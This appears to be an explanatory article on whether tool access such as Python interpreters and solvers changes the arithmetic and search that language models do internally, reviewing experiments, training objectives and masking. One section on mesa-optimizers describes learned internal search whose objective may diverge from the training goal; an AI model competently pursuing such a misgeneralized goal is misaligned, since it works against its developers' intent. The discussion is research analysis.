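# Whether tool access reduces the computation language models perform internally

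## The question and the concepts it needs

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word or a few digits. Many language models can also use tools, which are outside software such as Python interpreters, search engines and algebra packages. The model writes a short program or a query, and a separate system runs it and returns the output as text, which the model processes before it continues writing.

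A language model that multiplies badly can use software that multiplies without error. The model's own ability to multiply might then weaken from lack of practice, remain intact but unused, or even improve, if working with the tool teaches the model something it can later do alone.

### One product, three places to compute it

A language model can get the answer to 347 × 289, which is 100,283, directly from its network, from intermediate steps it writes down, or from a piece of software.

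A forward pass is one run of the network from its input to the next token. The network has a fixed number of layers, and a hard question gets no more of them than an easy one. If the prompt demands the bare answer, the model has nowhere to make notes, and the calculation has to happen in the numerical activity that flows from layer to layer. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, set out what this involves. Number the digits of each factor from the right, starting at zero, and call them $a_i$ and $b_j$. Column $k$ of the answer then needs every digit product that falls in that column, plus the carry from the column to its right:

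$$t_k = u_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\, b_{k-i}, \qquad u_k = \lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor, \qquad d_k = t_k - 10\,u_k$$

Here $t_k$ is the column's sum with the incoming carry included, $u_k$ the carry that goes on to the next column and $d_k$ the digit to write. The units column has no incoming carry, and digits that a factor lacks count as zero. For 347 × 289 the columns come out like this:

| Column | Digit products | Sum | Sum with carry | Digit | Carry |
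|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 7×9 | 63 | 63 | 3 | 6 |
| Tens | 7×8 + 4×9 | 92 | 98 | 8 | 9 |
| Hundreds | 7×2 + 4×8 + 3×9 | 73 | 82 | 2 | 8 |
| Thousands | 4×2 + 3×8 | 32 | 40 | 0 | 4 |
| Ten-thousands | 3×2 | 6 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| Hundred-thousands | none | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

On paper, people fill in these columns starting from the units. A language model usually writes numbers from left to right, so it has to begin with the 1 in the bottom row, which depends on the carries above it. If the hundreds column had carried 7 instead of 8, the thousands column would have totaled 39 and the answer would have had five digits.

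Small models mostly fail at this. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, gave five small open models only two factors and an equals sign, and allowed at most ten tokens for the answer. On pairs of three-digit numbers, Alibaba's Qwen3.5-2B was right 26.5% of the time and Google's Gemma-4-E2B 2.6%. Across all the factor sizes tested, Qwen3.5-2B's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average, so the model usually got the approximate size of the product right but not the exact digits.

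The evidence suggests that the fixed number of layers doesn't explain this. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) calculates an upper bound on how many simple operations a network can carry out in sequence between one readable token and the next. For the largest Gemma 3 model, the bound is 11,662 at the maximum input length. The usable depth may be far smaller, but a three-digit multiplication needs only a tiny fraction of that bound.

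Bai and colleagues trained a two-layer network to multiply four-digit numbers with 100% accuracy and no written steps at test time. Their training examples began with the full written working and lost a few tokens of it at each stage, until only the question and answer remained. With ordinary training on questions and answers alone, the same network stayed below 1% accuracy. A twelve-layer network did no better, because it learned the outer digits but failed to learn the middle ones. (Their networks wrote the units digit first, which removes the difficulty with the leading digit.) The arithmetic a forward pass can do thus depends heavily on training, so it is plausible that a tool present during training could change it.

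In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, a model does part of the work in the text it produces. To multiply 347 by 289, it writes 347 × 9 = 3,123, then 347 × 80 = 27,760, then 347 × 200 = 69,400, and adds the three. Each line becomes part of the input to later forward passes. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that in a Transformer, the standard design for language models, results from the late layers can reach the early ones only through text fed back in this way.

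The individual steps still happen inside the network and can go wrong. *Making LLMs Say What They Think* (2026) reproduces a long multiplication of 62 × 79 by the model Qwen3-8B. The model computes both partial products correctly, 558 and 4,340, but writes their sum as 4,858 instead of 4,898.

Even so, the gain from writing things down can be large. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 solved 14.2% of a set of multiplications at its minimal reasoning setting and 97.8% at its maximal one. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro gained less, from 20.6% to 42.2%. To count as correct, an answer had to match in the first fifteen significant digits.

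With a tool, the model writes something like `print(347 * 289)` and a Python interpreter returns 100283. The network doesn't have to compute the digit products or the carries. It still has to recognise that the question calls for multiplication, copy both factors into the program and copy the result into its answer. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on adding numbers of up to 100 digits and giving only the answer. As the numbers got longer, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution. Gemini made errors when it failed to call the tool or miscopied its output.

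### Tool calls and the training behind them

A tool call is text in an agreed format that outside software recognises and executes. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook on the later stages of training, describes how the model generates text until it emits a call, an outside program runs the call and inserts the output, and the model continues from there. In tool-integrated reasoning, a model solves a problem by alternating written reasoning with tool calls and their results. In one of Lambert's examples, a model partway through its reasoning writes a short Python function to compute the 50th Fibonacci number, receives 12586269025 and then answers.

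Models learn to call tools in further training, after their initial training on large amounts of text. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) to make each token of an example response more probable. For tool use, the examples are transcripts that contain calls, and the model learns from them how to format a call and when to make one.

In reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training raises the probability of the attempts that scored well. With an outcome-only reward, the score depends only on the final answer, and is typically 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. An attempt at 347 × 289 with the final answer 100,283 scores 1 whether the model produced the number directly, wrote out the long multiplication or used Python.

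### Four questions in one

The claim that tools reduce internal computation can mean at least four things, and they call for different evidence.

- Does the model skip the calculation on this occasion? With Python at hand, the network may compute nothing that resembles the columns above, or it may compute a rough product while it writes the call. The transcript looks the same either way, so an answer requires measurements of the network's activity.
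- Does the model lose an ability it had? This calls for a test of the same model, without the tool, before and after it trains with the tool.
- Does the model stop gaining an ability it would otherwise have acquired? A network that never multiplied well has nothing to lose, yet the same training without Python might have taught it. Only a second model, trained in the same way but without the tool, can show the difference.
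- Does the model become less likely to develop internal search, meaning a learned procedure that generates options and compares them? This is about the kind of algorithm that training produces, and accuracy on arithmetic says little about it.

Discussions of tool use often treat skipping a computation as losing the ability to do it. *AdaTIR* (2026), which presents a training method that reduces the number of tool calls, uses the phrase "cognitive offloading" for over-reliance on outside help with simple steps. The phrase describes a habit, and a model's habit of calling Python doesn't show what it could do without Python, just as using a calculator to work out 12 × 11 doesn't show whether a person still knows the answer.

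### Replacement, retention and internalization

Three competing hypotheses concern losses and gains in tool-free accuracy, the share of problems a model solves when no tool is available.

The replacement hypothesis holds that a model trained with a tool loses, or never gains, the ability the tool supplies. It predicts that the model's tool-free accuracy after training will be lower than before training, or lower than that of a matched model trained without the tool. The retention hypothesis holds that the ability stays in the model's weights while the model also learns to call the tool. It predicts that the model's tool-free accuracy will be about the same as the matched model's and no lower than before training. The internalization hypothesis holds that the model learns, by training with the tool, to do the tool's work without it. It predicts that the model will have higher tool-free accuracy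 than the matched model. Improvement over the model's starting accuracy is not enough to establish internalization, because practice on the same problems without the tool might have produced the same improvement.

Few experiments include the matched counterpart, a model given the same training without the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026) includes one in its study of models that can crop and enlarge parts of an image. It ran the same 200 steps of reinforcement learning with and without the tool, and compared the two versions' tool-free accuracy at 21 points during training. Their accuracy stayed close throughout, as expected under retention.

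*Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) found a slight difference consistent with internalization. An image-reasoning agent trained under a complete ban on tools reached 58.1%, 1.1% below an otherwise identical agent that had used tools in about a fifth of its early attempts and then abandoned them. A gap this small is weak evidence until it is replicated. But *Tool-to-Self* (2026) describes the internalization from ordinary reinforcement learning with visual tools as incidental and unstable. None of these findings transfer directly to multiplication, because cropping an image gives the model a better view rather than doing a calculation for it.

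For mathematics, *AdaTIR* reports a lead of 4.8 percentage points over other methods on AIME 2024, a competition for secondary-school students, when the test environment blocked all tool calls and the model could reason only in writing. The paper interprets this lead as a sign of internalization. But the lead could also appear if the other methods had weakened the model's ability to solve problems without tools and *AdaTIR* had only preserved it.

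Two details of a tool-free test can change its result. The first is whether the model may write out its reasoning. If it may, the test measures the model's internal computation and its written work together. A model could then lose much of its ability to do arithmetic directly without a drop in its score, because it could do long multiplication in writing instead. The gap between GPT-5's two settings gives an idea of how much writing can make up for such a loss.

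The prompt's description of the tool also matters. A model may fail because it keeps trying, out of habit, to call a tool that does not respond, and this failure doesn't show whether it can do the task without the tool. *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* therefore rejects a baseline in which the prompt describes the tool but the environment blocks its use, because recovery from that artificial handicap would look like a benefit of the tool.

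### Mesa-optimizers

The question about internal search comes from AI safety, and its vocabulary comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score well on an objective represented inside the system. Gradient descent, the usual training method, is an optimizer in this sense because it searches possible weights for ones that perform better. They call it the base optimizer because it selects the model. A mesa-optimizer is a trained model that itself runs such a search.

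A chess program that generates possible continuations, rates the resulting positions and picks the best move qualifies. Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible that a network trained to play chess well, without being given a search procedure, would have to learn something like a tree search internally. Long multiplication does not qualify, because the column procedure leads to one answer without comparing alternatives.

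AI alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, worry that such a search could arise without anyone planning it and drive a system to extreme actions. They also worry that the search's objective might match the training objective only on the training examples. For example, an agent rewarded for reaching doors that all happen to be red might learn to seek red things, and then competently pursue red things where the doors are blue.

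Tools can supply search as well as arithmetic, and Hubinger and colleagues suggest that if designers build search into a system, training might be less likely to produce it inside the model. Measuring accuracy without the tool is not enough to test this suggestion, because whether a system is an optimizer depends on the algorithm it runs. A network that plays good chess unaided might be searching, or it might be applying a very large stock of learned rules of thumb. Brown-Cohen and colleagues argue from results in complexity theory that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning within a single forward pass. If so, a long search would have to run through written reasoning, which people could at least read.

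## What a model hands over when it writes a program

A call such as `print(347 * 289)` passes a single multiplication to Python. A longer program passes a chain of calculations, and some tools also work out which steps to take. The amount of computation left for the network therefore depends on what the model writes in the call.

### From word problem to program

In November 2022, two research groups published nearly the same method for solving word problems with code. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan et al., 2022) called it program-aided language models, and *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma et al., 2022) called it program of thoughts. Both groups mainly used Codex, an OpenAI model for writing code, without changing its weights. They put a few examples in the prompt, each pairing a question with a Python program, and Codex then wrote a similar program for a new question.

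One example asks how much money Olivia has left if she starts with $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. The program stores 23, 5 and 3 under descriptive names, multiplies the number of bagels by the price and subtracts the product from the starting sum. An interpreter runs the finished program, and the last variable holds the answer, 8. With written reasoning, the model would also have to produce the intermediate result, 15, which appears nowhere in the program.

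Gao and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Codex solved 19.7% of them when it answered immediately, 65.6% with written reasoning and 72.0% with programs. They then replaced one number in each question with a random integer of up to seven digits. Codex's accuracy fell to 23.1% with written reasoning and 61.2% with programs. In 16 of the 25 cases they inspected, Codex wrote nearly the same steps for the large numbers as for the small ones, so most of the loss came from arithmetic.

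Chen and colleagues found a similar gap on GSM8K, where the model solved 71.6% of problems with programs and 63.1% with written reasoning. The gap was wider on FinQA, a set of questions about financial reports with figures in the millions, where the model solved 64.5% with programs and 40.4% with written reasoning. With GPT-4, a stronger model, the gap narrowed to about 5 points on GSM8K and 16 on FinQA.

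Correct arithmetic explains only part of the gain. When Chen and colleagues kept Codex's written reasoning and had a calculator correct its equations, accuracy on GSM8K rose only to 65.4%. They blame the rigid way the calculator's results were put back into the text. Programs also handle repetition well. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, it will get a chain of 50 additions right less than 1% of the time. A Python program can do the whole chain with a loop of a few lines.

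### Handing over the plan as well

A program of this kind still fixes the order of the steps. Suppose two numbers add up to 3 and differ by 1, and the question asks for the larger. To calculate it in Python, the model has to find a formula first, such as (3 + 1) / 2. With a symbolic solver, it can write the two conditions as they stand, x + y = 3 and x − y = 1, and ask for x. The solver finds the steps. (The line between the two methods isn't sharp, because some of the programs in *Program of Thoughts Prompting* call a Python algebra package to solve an equation.)

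Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *SatLM*, divide problem solving into parsing the question into a formal description, planning the steps and executing them. The methods then differ in who does what:

| Method | Parsing | Planning | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | Model | Model | Model |
| Program | Model | Model | Interpreter |
| Conditions for a solver | Model | Solver | Solver |

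On GSM8K problems that require systems of equations, Codex solved 69.4% with a solver, 43.4% with ordinary programs and 46.5% with written reasoning. On GSM8K as a whole, the solver had no advantage over programs (71.8% against 72.7%). Ye and colleagues suggest that some problems already state the steps, which leaves little planning to hand over to the solver.

A solver guarantees that its answer follows from the conditions it received. It can't check whether those conditions match the question, but it can detect some bad translations, because their conditions contradict each other or allow several answers. On the equation problems, the solver returned an answer 90.0% of the time, and 77.1% of those answers were right, while ordinary programs returned an answer 95.8% of the time, but only 45.2% of those were right.

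*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to logic puzzles and added a step in which the model revises its formulas after an error message from the solver. GPT-4 solved 87.6% of a set of ordering puzzles with a solver and 75.3% with written reasoning. On PrOntoQA, a set of artificial deduction problems that a reader can solve by chaining rules forward, it solved 83.2% with a solver and 98.8% with written reasoning.

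Translation was the weak point on harder questions. For logic questions from the American law school admission test, the solver could run only 32.6% of GPT-4's translations, and 60.0% of those gave the right answer. Repair raised the share that ran to 39.8%, but only 58.8% of those were right. Error messages help fix faulty grammar but not a misread question. In one case, GPT-4 confused "above" with "below" and wrote a valid condition with the wrong meaning.

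Delegation changes the kinds of mistakes as well as their number. *LINC* (2023), which combines a language model with a theorem prover for first-order logic, reports that this combination's errors differ greatly in type and frequency from those of written reasoning, and suggests that the two methods could complement each other.

### What stays with the model

The model has to turn the question into something a machine can run. Chen and colleagues examined 198 failures on TAT-QA, a set of questions about tables and text in finance. Codex gave a variable the wrong value in 47% of them, wrote the wrong calculation in 33%, and did both in 15%. They judged the remaining 5% to be correct after all. Translation can also require knowledge that the question leaves out. Ye and colleagues give a problem in which the model has to recognize that "animals" refers to the chickens and cows together before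 it can write the equation.

*Program of Thoughts Prompting* reports two further experiments that indicate how demanding this work is. Variable names don't affect how Python runs a program, but Codex's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 71.6% to 60.2% when it had to use a, b and c instead of descriptive names. When it had to write one equation for the whole problem instead of several short steps, accuracy fell to 45.8%. An interpreter evaluates a long equation as reliably as a short one, so the model must have made the additional errors while writing the equation.

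The model also chooses the algorithm. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (Lin and Xu, 2025) describes a geometry problem in which the model first derives an equation in writing, then writes a program that goes through pairs of whole numbers and checks whether the equation has a solution for each. Python does the checking, but the model reduces the geometry to a list of pairs before the call.

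Finally, the model has to interpret the program's output. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, a program returns 2.05 as the number of hours until two trains meet. The trains set off at 11 a.m. and the question asks for a time of day, so the model still has to convert the output to 1:03 p.m.

A program can run without error and still be wrong. In *Towards Effective Code-Integrated Reasoning*, Bai, Min and colleagues (2025) looked at 960 responses to competition problems by a model that can run code while it reasons. They found that 36.0% of the wrong responses contained only code that ran without error, while 39.4% of the correct ones contained at least one piece of code that failed. They suggest that an error message makes the model revise its work, while a plausible number can lead it to stop reasoning too early.

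### A search in a few lines

The same division of labor applies to search. In the game of 24, a player gets four numbers and has to reach 24 with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, using each number once. For 1, 3, 4 and 6, a model could write this:

```python
from itertools import permutations, product

for a, b, c, d in permutations([1, 3, 4, 6]):
    for p, q, r in product("+-*/", repeat=3):
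        for e in (f"(({a}{p}{b}){q}{c}){r}{d}",
                  f"({a}{p}({b}{q}{c})){r}{d}",
                  f"({a}{p}{b}){q}({c}{r}{d})",
                  f"{a}{p}(({b}{q}{c}){r}{d})",
                  f"{a}{p}({b}{q}({c}{r}{d}))"):
            try:
                if abs(eval(e) - 24) < 1e-9:
                    print(e)
            except ZeroDivisionError:
                pass
```

Four distinct numbers have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders. Each of the three gaps between them takes one of four operators, which makes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 choices, and there are five ways to place the brackets. The program therefore tries 24 × 64 × 5 = 7,680 expressions. It prints `6/(1-(3/4))`, a solution that people tend to miss because its intermediate results are fractions.

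Python generates the candidates, evaluates them and discards the failures. The model never has to compare expressions, but it must define the search space. If it omits the fifth bracketing, the program prints nothing, because the only solution for these four numbers uses that bracketing.

The model also supplies the test for success, and errors there can be less obvious. With the numbers 3, 3, 8 and 8, the expression 8 / (3 − 8/3) equals 24 exactly, but Python's floating-point arithmetic rounds 8/3 and gives a result slightly below 24. A test for exact equality would reject this correct answer, so the program above allows a tiny difference.

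### What a token budget rules out

Writing out all 7,680 candidate expressions at roughly ten tokens each would take about 77,000 tokens, while the program takes a few hundred. Lin and Xu generalize from savings like this to a formal argument that tools extend what a model can solve. The argument consists of two theorems with quite different assumptions.

The first uses a random oracle, an imaginary box that assigns a random string of $m$ bits to every input and always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose that solving problem $x$ requires the box's output. A model with access to the box makes a call and copies the string. The same model without access has to guess, so its probability of writing a given correct solution $y^*$ is smaller by a factor of $2^m$:

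$$q_{\text{text}}(y^* \mid x) = p_{\text{tool}}(y^* \mid x)\cdot 2^{-m}$$

For a long enough string, there is a threshold $\varepsilon$ such that the model produces $y^*$ with probability above $\varepsilon$ when it has the tool and below $\varepsilon$ when it doesn't. Lin and Xu conclude that the tool strictly enlarges the set of solutions the model can realistically produce. This matters to them because, by an earlier theorem, reinforcement learning on text alone can't lead a model to a solution that had zero probability at the start.

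The argument fits information that exists only outside the model, such as the contents of a database. It fits arithmetic less well, since 347 × 289 follows from rules that a model can apply by itself. It also has a gap relevant to replacement. The proof that the tool takes nothing away relies on the fact that a model with a tool can always answer without calling it, and so can still give every text-only solution some probability above zero. But the theorem is about probabilities above $\varepsilon$. A model that strongly tends to call Python might give a text-only solution a much smaller probability than before, and the proof doesn't exclude that.

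In the second theorem, which concerns length, Lin and Xu group solutions by the algorithm they carry out and ask which algorithms fit into a budget of $B$ tokens, counting the prompt, the model's writing and the tool's inputs and outputs. A loop over $n$ cases takes about the same number of tokens whatever $n$ is, while writing out every case takes a number proportional to $n$. For any fixed budget, a large enough $n$ therefore makes the written version too long while the program still fits.

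This assumes that the model can write the correct program, that the input and output are short, and that running time doesn't count. One line of code can solve a system of a thousand equations in a thousand unknowns, but if the million coefficients have to appear in the prompt, they use up the token budget before the model starts. The theorem also compares ways of carrying out the same algorithm, and a model without a tool may know a better algorithm. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to 10 million one by one would be too long for any response, but the formula n(n + 1)/2 gives 50,000,005,000,000 in one line. The theorem rules out only particular procedures. A problem is unsolvable without a tool only if no shorter procedure exists or the model doesn't know one.

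Lin and Xu tested the idea with Qwen3-8B. They trained one version by reinforcement learning to use Python and compared it with the original model reasoning in text, giving each up to 256 attempts per problem and at most 16,384 tokens per response. They counted a problem as solved if any attempt was right, because they wanted to find out which problems each model could solve at all. Of 512 very hard competition problems, 15.4% were solved only by the version with Python and 1.8% only by the original model.

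The advantage remained on problems that depend mainly on mathematical insight. In the groups that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rated least suited to computation, the version with Python still led by about 9% after 256 attempts. But that version also had extra training that the original model lacked, so the experiment doesn't show how much the tool and the training each contributed.

Bai, Min and colleagues come closer to separating the two. They took Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model for mathematics, before and after reinforcement learning with a code interpreter, and tested both versions with and without code. When they allowed many attempts per problem, the version from before the training solved the most, provided that the prompt invited it to use code. So access to Python extended the model's reach without any training in tool use. (After the training, the model did much worse when it couldn't run its code,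 which is a matter for the tests with the tool removed.)

The trained model also used fewer tokens. It averaged 34.4% on three competition benchmarks with responses of 1,726 tokens, while Qwen3-8B, reasoning in text under a limit of about 10,000 tokens, reached 33.0% with 9,705. Code generally improved results, but it helped little in geometry, where success depended more on setting up the figure correctly than on calculating precisely.

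### A tool that only remembers

Python takes over calculation, but a tool can also extend what a model can do by storing text while the network does the calculation. *To Infinity and Beyond* (Malach, Saremi and colleagues, 2025) studies this with state space models, an alternative to Transformers. A Transformer can access everything in its context, so its memory grows with the text. A state space model compresses what it has processed into a memory of fixed size, so it needs fewer computing resources for long texts.

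The model's fixed-size memory limits the length of the numbers it can add. A memory of $b$ bits can be in at most $2^b$ states, and everything the model writes from a given moment on depends on its state at that moment. Longer numbers have more possible sums, so at some length the model has too few states to tell them apart. Malach and colleagues prove that neither written reasoning of any length nor a single tool call removes this limit, because the model still has to generate the whole answer from its fixed memory afterwards.

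Repeated calls to an outside memory remove the limit on length. The proof uses the memory as the tape of a Turing machine, the standard theoretical model of a computer, so the language model only has to learn the next step for each combination of machine state and tape symbol. The proof shows that for every computable task of this kind, there is training data from which a simple learning algorithm acquires a procedure that works at any length. That algorithm matches strings, whereas real networks are trained by gradient descent.

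In the experiments, the researchers trained Mamba, a state space model, to add numbers of up to five digits. Its tool could only move a pointer along the text and read the symbol there, so Mamba had to add each pair of digits and keep track of the carry itself. It then added 1,000-digit numbers without error. With no tool, or with only a single call, it generalized little or not at all to longer numbers.

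The training examples came from a script that followed long addition step by step, so Mamba learned to execute an algorithm people had chosen. It generalized less well on the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three rods. After training on up to eight disks, its best run solved 49% of twelve-disk puzzles. Still, the addition result shows that a model can depend completely on a tool while doing all the arithmetic in its own network.

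### Does writing code help before anything runs?

A program could help a model even if nobody ran it, because code might be a clearer way to think than prose. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, tested this on 40 tasks with checkable answers, including arithmetic, sorting and route planning. In the first condition, the model reasoned in prose and the prompt forbade code. In the second, it wrote a Python program, worked through it in writing and gave the answer it arrived at. In the third, Python ran the same program. The percentages of correct answers were:

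| Test | Prose | Code worked through by the model | Code run by Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 tasks, six models | 17.2 | 17.4 | 48.8 |
| NP-hard tasks, six models | 17.6 | 16.8 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.4, subset | 42.6 | 41.4 | 54.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, subset | 52.7 | 73.4 | 77.5 |

For the six models together, writing code made no measurable difference unless Python ran it. The gain from running it was especially large on NP-hard tasks, which have no known fast general method and often require a search through many options. When a program was bad, the model rarely got the right answer by working through it without Python. Python got the right answer and the model didn't in 33.1% of cases, while the reverse happened in only 1.6%. About 70% of the failures when Python ran the code were programs that ran normally but returned a wrong answer.

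Claude Opus 4.6 seems to be an exception, since its accuracy was over 20 points higher with worked-through code than with prose, before any execution. But the prose figure covers 330 answers and the code figure only 158, because Tong and colleagues could not read the remaining outputs in the required format. If the readable outputs came from easier problems, the difference is weak evidence about the effect of code. GPT-5.4, with 350 answers in both conditions, showed no benefit.

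In an earlier experiment, Gao and colleagues had Codex write a program and then state the result itself. It solved only 23.2% of GSM8K, compared with 65.6% when it reasoned in writing. The bagel program suggests why. It names the money spent without giving its value, 15, so a model that has to state the result straight after the code must do the whole calculation in its forward passes. Tong and colleagues let their models write out the values while working through the code, which may be why code did as well as prose in their test.

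In the third experiment, code did help without a tool. Ye and colleagues had Codex write the conditions of a problem formally and then solve them in writing. On problems with systems of equations, Codex scored 54.5% this way, compared with 46.5% for ordinary written reasoning and 69.4% with the solver. Much of the difficulty in those problems is working out how the quantities relate, which a formal description can help with. The tasks in the 2026 comparison mostly state the relations outright, and the hard part is carrying out a long procedure without a mistake.

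## What training rewards when a tool is available

When a model uses a Python interpreter to multiply two numbers, it gets the right product whether or not it could have found it alone. The effect of many such calls during training on the model's own arithmetic depends on which parts of a transcript the training objective scores and how it scores them.

### Which tokens count

Suppose a training transcript contains the call `print(347 * 289)`, the output 100283 and a final answer. Supervised fine-tuning works by reducing a number called the loss:

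$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log \pi(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1})$$

Here $x_t$ is the $t$-th token, $\pi$ is the probability the model gives it based on the earlier tokens, and $m_t$ is the loss mask, which is 1 for tokens that count toward the loss and 0 for the rest.

With a mask of 1 on the tool's output, the model has to predict 100283 from the call. If the output were a single token, it would add 4.6 to the loss when the model gave it a probability of 1%, and 0.1 when the model gave it 90%. Gradient descent can reduce this part of the loss by making the model better at multiplying in the forward pass or by making it memorize the product.

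If the tool's output has a loss mask of 0, the model isn't trained to produce that output. It still learns to use the output, which stays in its context, for example by copying it into the answer.

Models may learn little even from the unmasked exercise, given that the small networks in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* learned multiplication poorly from questions and answers alone.

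*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), which introduced GSM8K, left the tool's results unmasked. It added calculator notes such as `<<4*2=8>>` to the worked solutions and treated them as ordinary text in training, so the model had to predict the 8 as well. At test time, a calculator replaced whatever the model put after the equals sign, unless the calculator failed on the expression. *Toolformer* (2023) fine-tuned an open model, GPT-J, on web text with tool calls inserted. Ordinary next-token training on such text also trains the model to predict the tools' results.

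Later work with reinforcement learning usually masks them. Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, and Li, Zou and Liu (2025), in *ToRL*, trained models to solve competition problems with Python and excluded its output from the loss. Both groups wanted more stable training, and Li and colleagues also wanted to keep the model from memorizing particular outputs. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, gives the same rule: train on the tokens the model chose and mask everything else. (There are exceptions, such as *ECHO* (2026), which deliberately adds a small loss on terminal output.)

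In reinforcement learning, the mask also keeps training from penalizing correct tool outputs. Training lowers the probability of the tokens in a failed attempt, so if a model received 100283 from Python and then miscopied it, unmasked training would make the correct product less likely.

Direct comparisons favor masking tool output from the training loss, but they come from search tasks. *Search-R1* (2025), which trained models to look up facts, reports steadier training and better results with retrieved text masked. In *ZeroSearch* (2025), a small Llama model averaged 36.1% on seven sets of factual questions with the mask and 34.5% without it. These results are weak evidence about what a model would learn from unmasked arithmetic, because it could learn the rules of multiplication but no rule that would predict a retrieved passage.

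### Eight attempts at one problem

Once the tool's output is masked, the reward acts only on what the model writes. Group-relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used form of reinforcement learning, compares the model's attempts at a problem with each other. Attempt $i$ with reward $R_i$ gets the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{std}(R)}$$

where the mean and standard deviation cover all attempts at that problem. Training raises the probability of every token the model wrote in an attempt with a positive advantage and lowers it where the advantage is negative.

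Suppose a model tries 347 × 289 eight times. Four attempts call Python and are all correct. In the other four, the model calculates unaided and gets two right. With outcome-only reward, the mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation 0.43:

| Attempts | Number | Reward | Advantage of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| With Python, correct | 4 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Unaided, correct | 2 | 1 | +0.58 |
| Unaided, wrong | 2 | 0 | −1.73 |

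(Li and colleagues give wrong answers −1 instead of 0. The advantages come out the same, because the formula removes the difference in scale.)

The average advantage is +0.58 for attempts with Python and −0.58 for unaided ones, so the model becomes more likely to call Python. But each of the two correct unaided attempts is reinforced exactly as much as each attempt with Python. Training makes their digits and carries more likely and those of the wrong attempts less likely. The model therefore calculates without Python less often but still gets some training in it.

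That practice diminishes as more attempts call Python. Suppose seven of the eight attempts call Python successfully and one is unaided. If the unaided attempt is wrong, its advantage is −2.65. If it is right, all eight rewards are equal and every advantage is zero. Outcome-only reward therefore still penalizes unaided mistakes but reinforces unaided successes only if some of the calls fail. Once every attempt calls Python and succeeds, the problem provides no training signal.

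Groups without a signal are common. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) trained a model to solve number puzzles with a calculator. In one run, they discarded every group whose attempts were all right or all wrong, which removed 60.7% of the groups.

### Losing an ability or only neglecting it

Masked outputs and groups with equal rewards contribute no update to the weights, so they can keep an ability from improving but can't erase it. A growing preference for Python doesn't necessarily erase it either. The model loses the ability only if training changes the weights that the calculation depends on.

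The same weights serve many tasks, so an update that improves a model's Python code may also disturb its arithmetic, an effect called interference. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) found that computer-terminal agents fine-tuned only on their own actions predicted the terminal's output less well than the base model did. This shows that an ability can decline when training leaves it out, although predicting terminal output is different from multiplying.

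Training on failed unaided attempts may also damage the model's ability to work without the tool. A long multiplication with one wrong carry may contain ten correct lines, and training lowers the probability of all of them. This affects steps the model gets right only some of the time more than steps it writes with near certainty, which hardly change because training moves a token's probability less as it approaches 1.

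Regularization, a set of methods that restrain how weights develop, can either reduce or help preserve the computation a model performs internally. Weight decay shrinks all weights a little at every step, whether or not the current task uses them. In Xu and Wang's main runs, the learning rate was 0.00001 and the decay setting was 0.0001. Weight decay in its usual form multiplies these two numbers, so each step would shrink a weight by one part in a billion, or about 0.00002% over 200 steps, which is too little to harm a model's arithmetic.

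A KL penalty discourages a model from diverging from its original version, which should help preserve its existing abilities. But the penalty compares the two versions only on text sampled during training. When almost every attempt calls Python, the penalty does little to directly protect the model's ability to calculate without it. Feng and colleagues set the penalty to zero, and Li and colleagues left it out.

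Training with a tool can easily give a model too little practice to gain an ability. Losing an ability it already has requires something like interference, and we can't tell from the reward formula how much interference occurs.

### ReTool and ToRL

Feng and colleagues used an automatic process to replace manual calculations in written solutions to mathematics problems with code and its output, wherever code would help. They then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on the rewritten solutions, so the model learned to write a program where it would otherwise have written out the calculation.

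They then applied reinforcement learning with PPO, which compares an attempt's reward with a learned estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. A correct answer scored 1 and a wrong one −1, with no bonus for code that ran. The table gives accuracy on two years of AIME, in percent:

| Version of the model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.7 | not given |
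| Fine-tuned on rewritten solutions, with Python | 40.9 | 34.5 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning in text only | 40.0 | 36.7 |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with Python | 67.0 | 49.3 |

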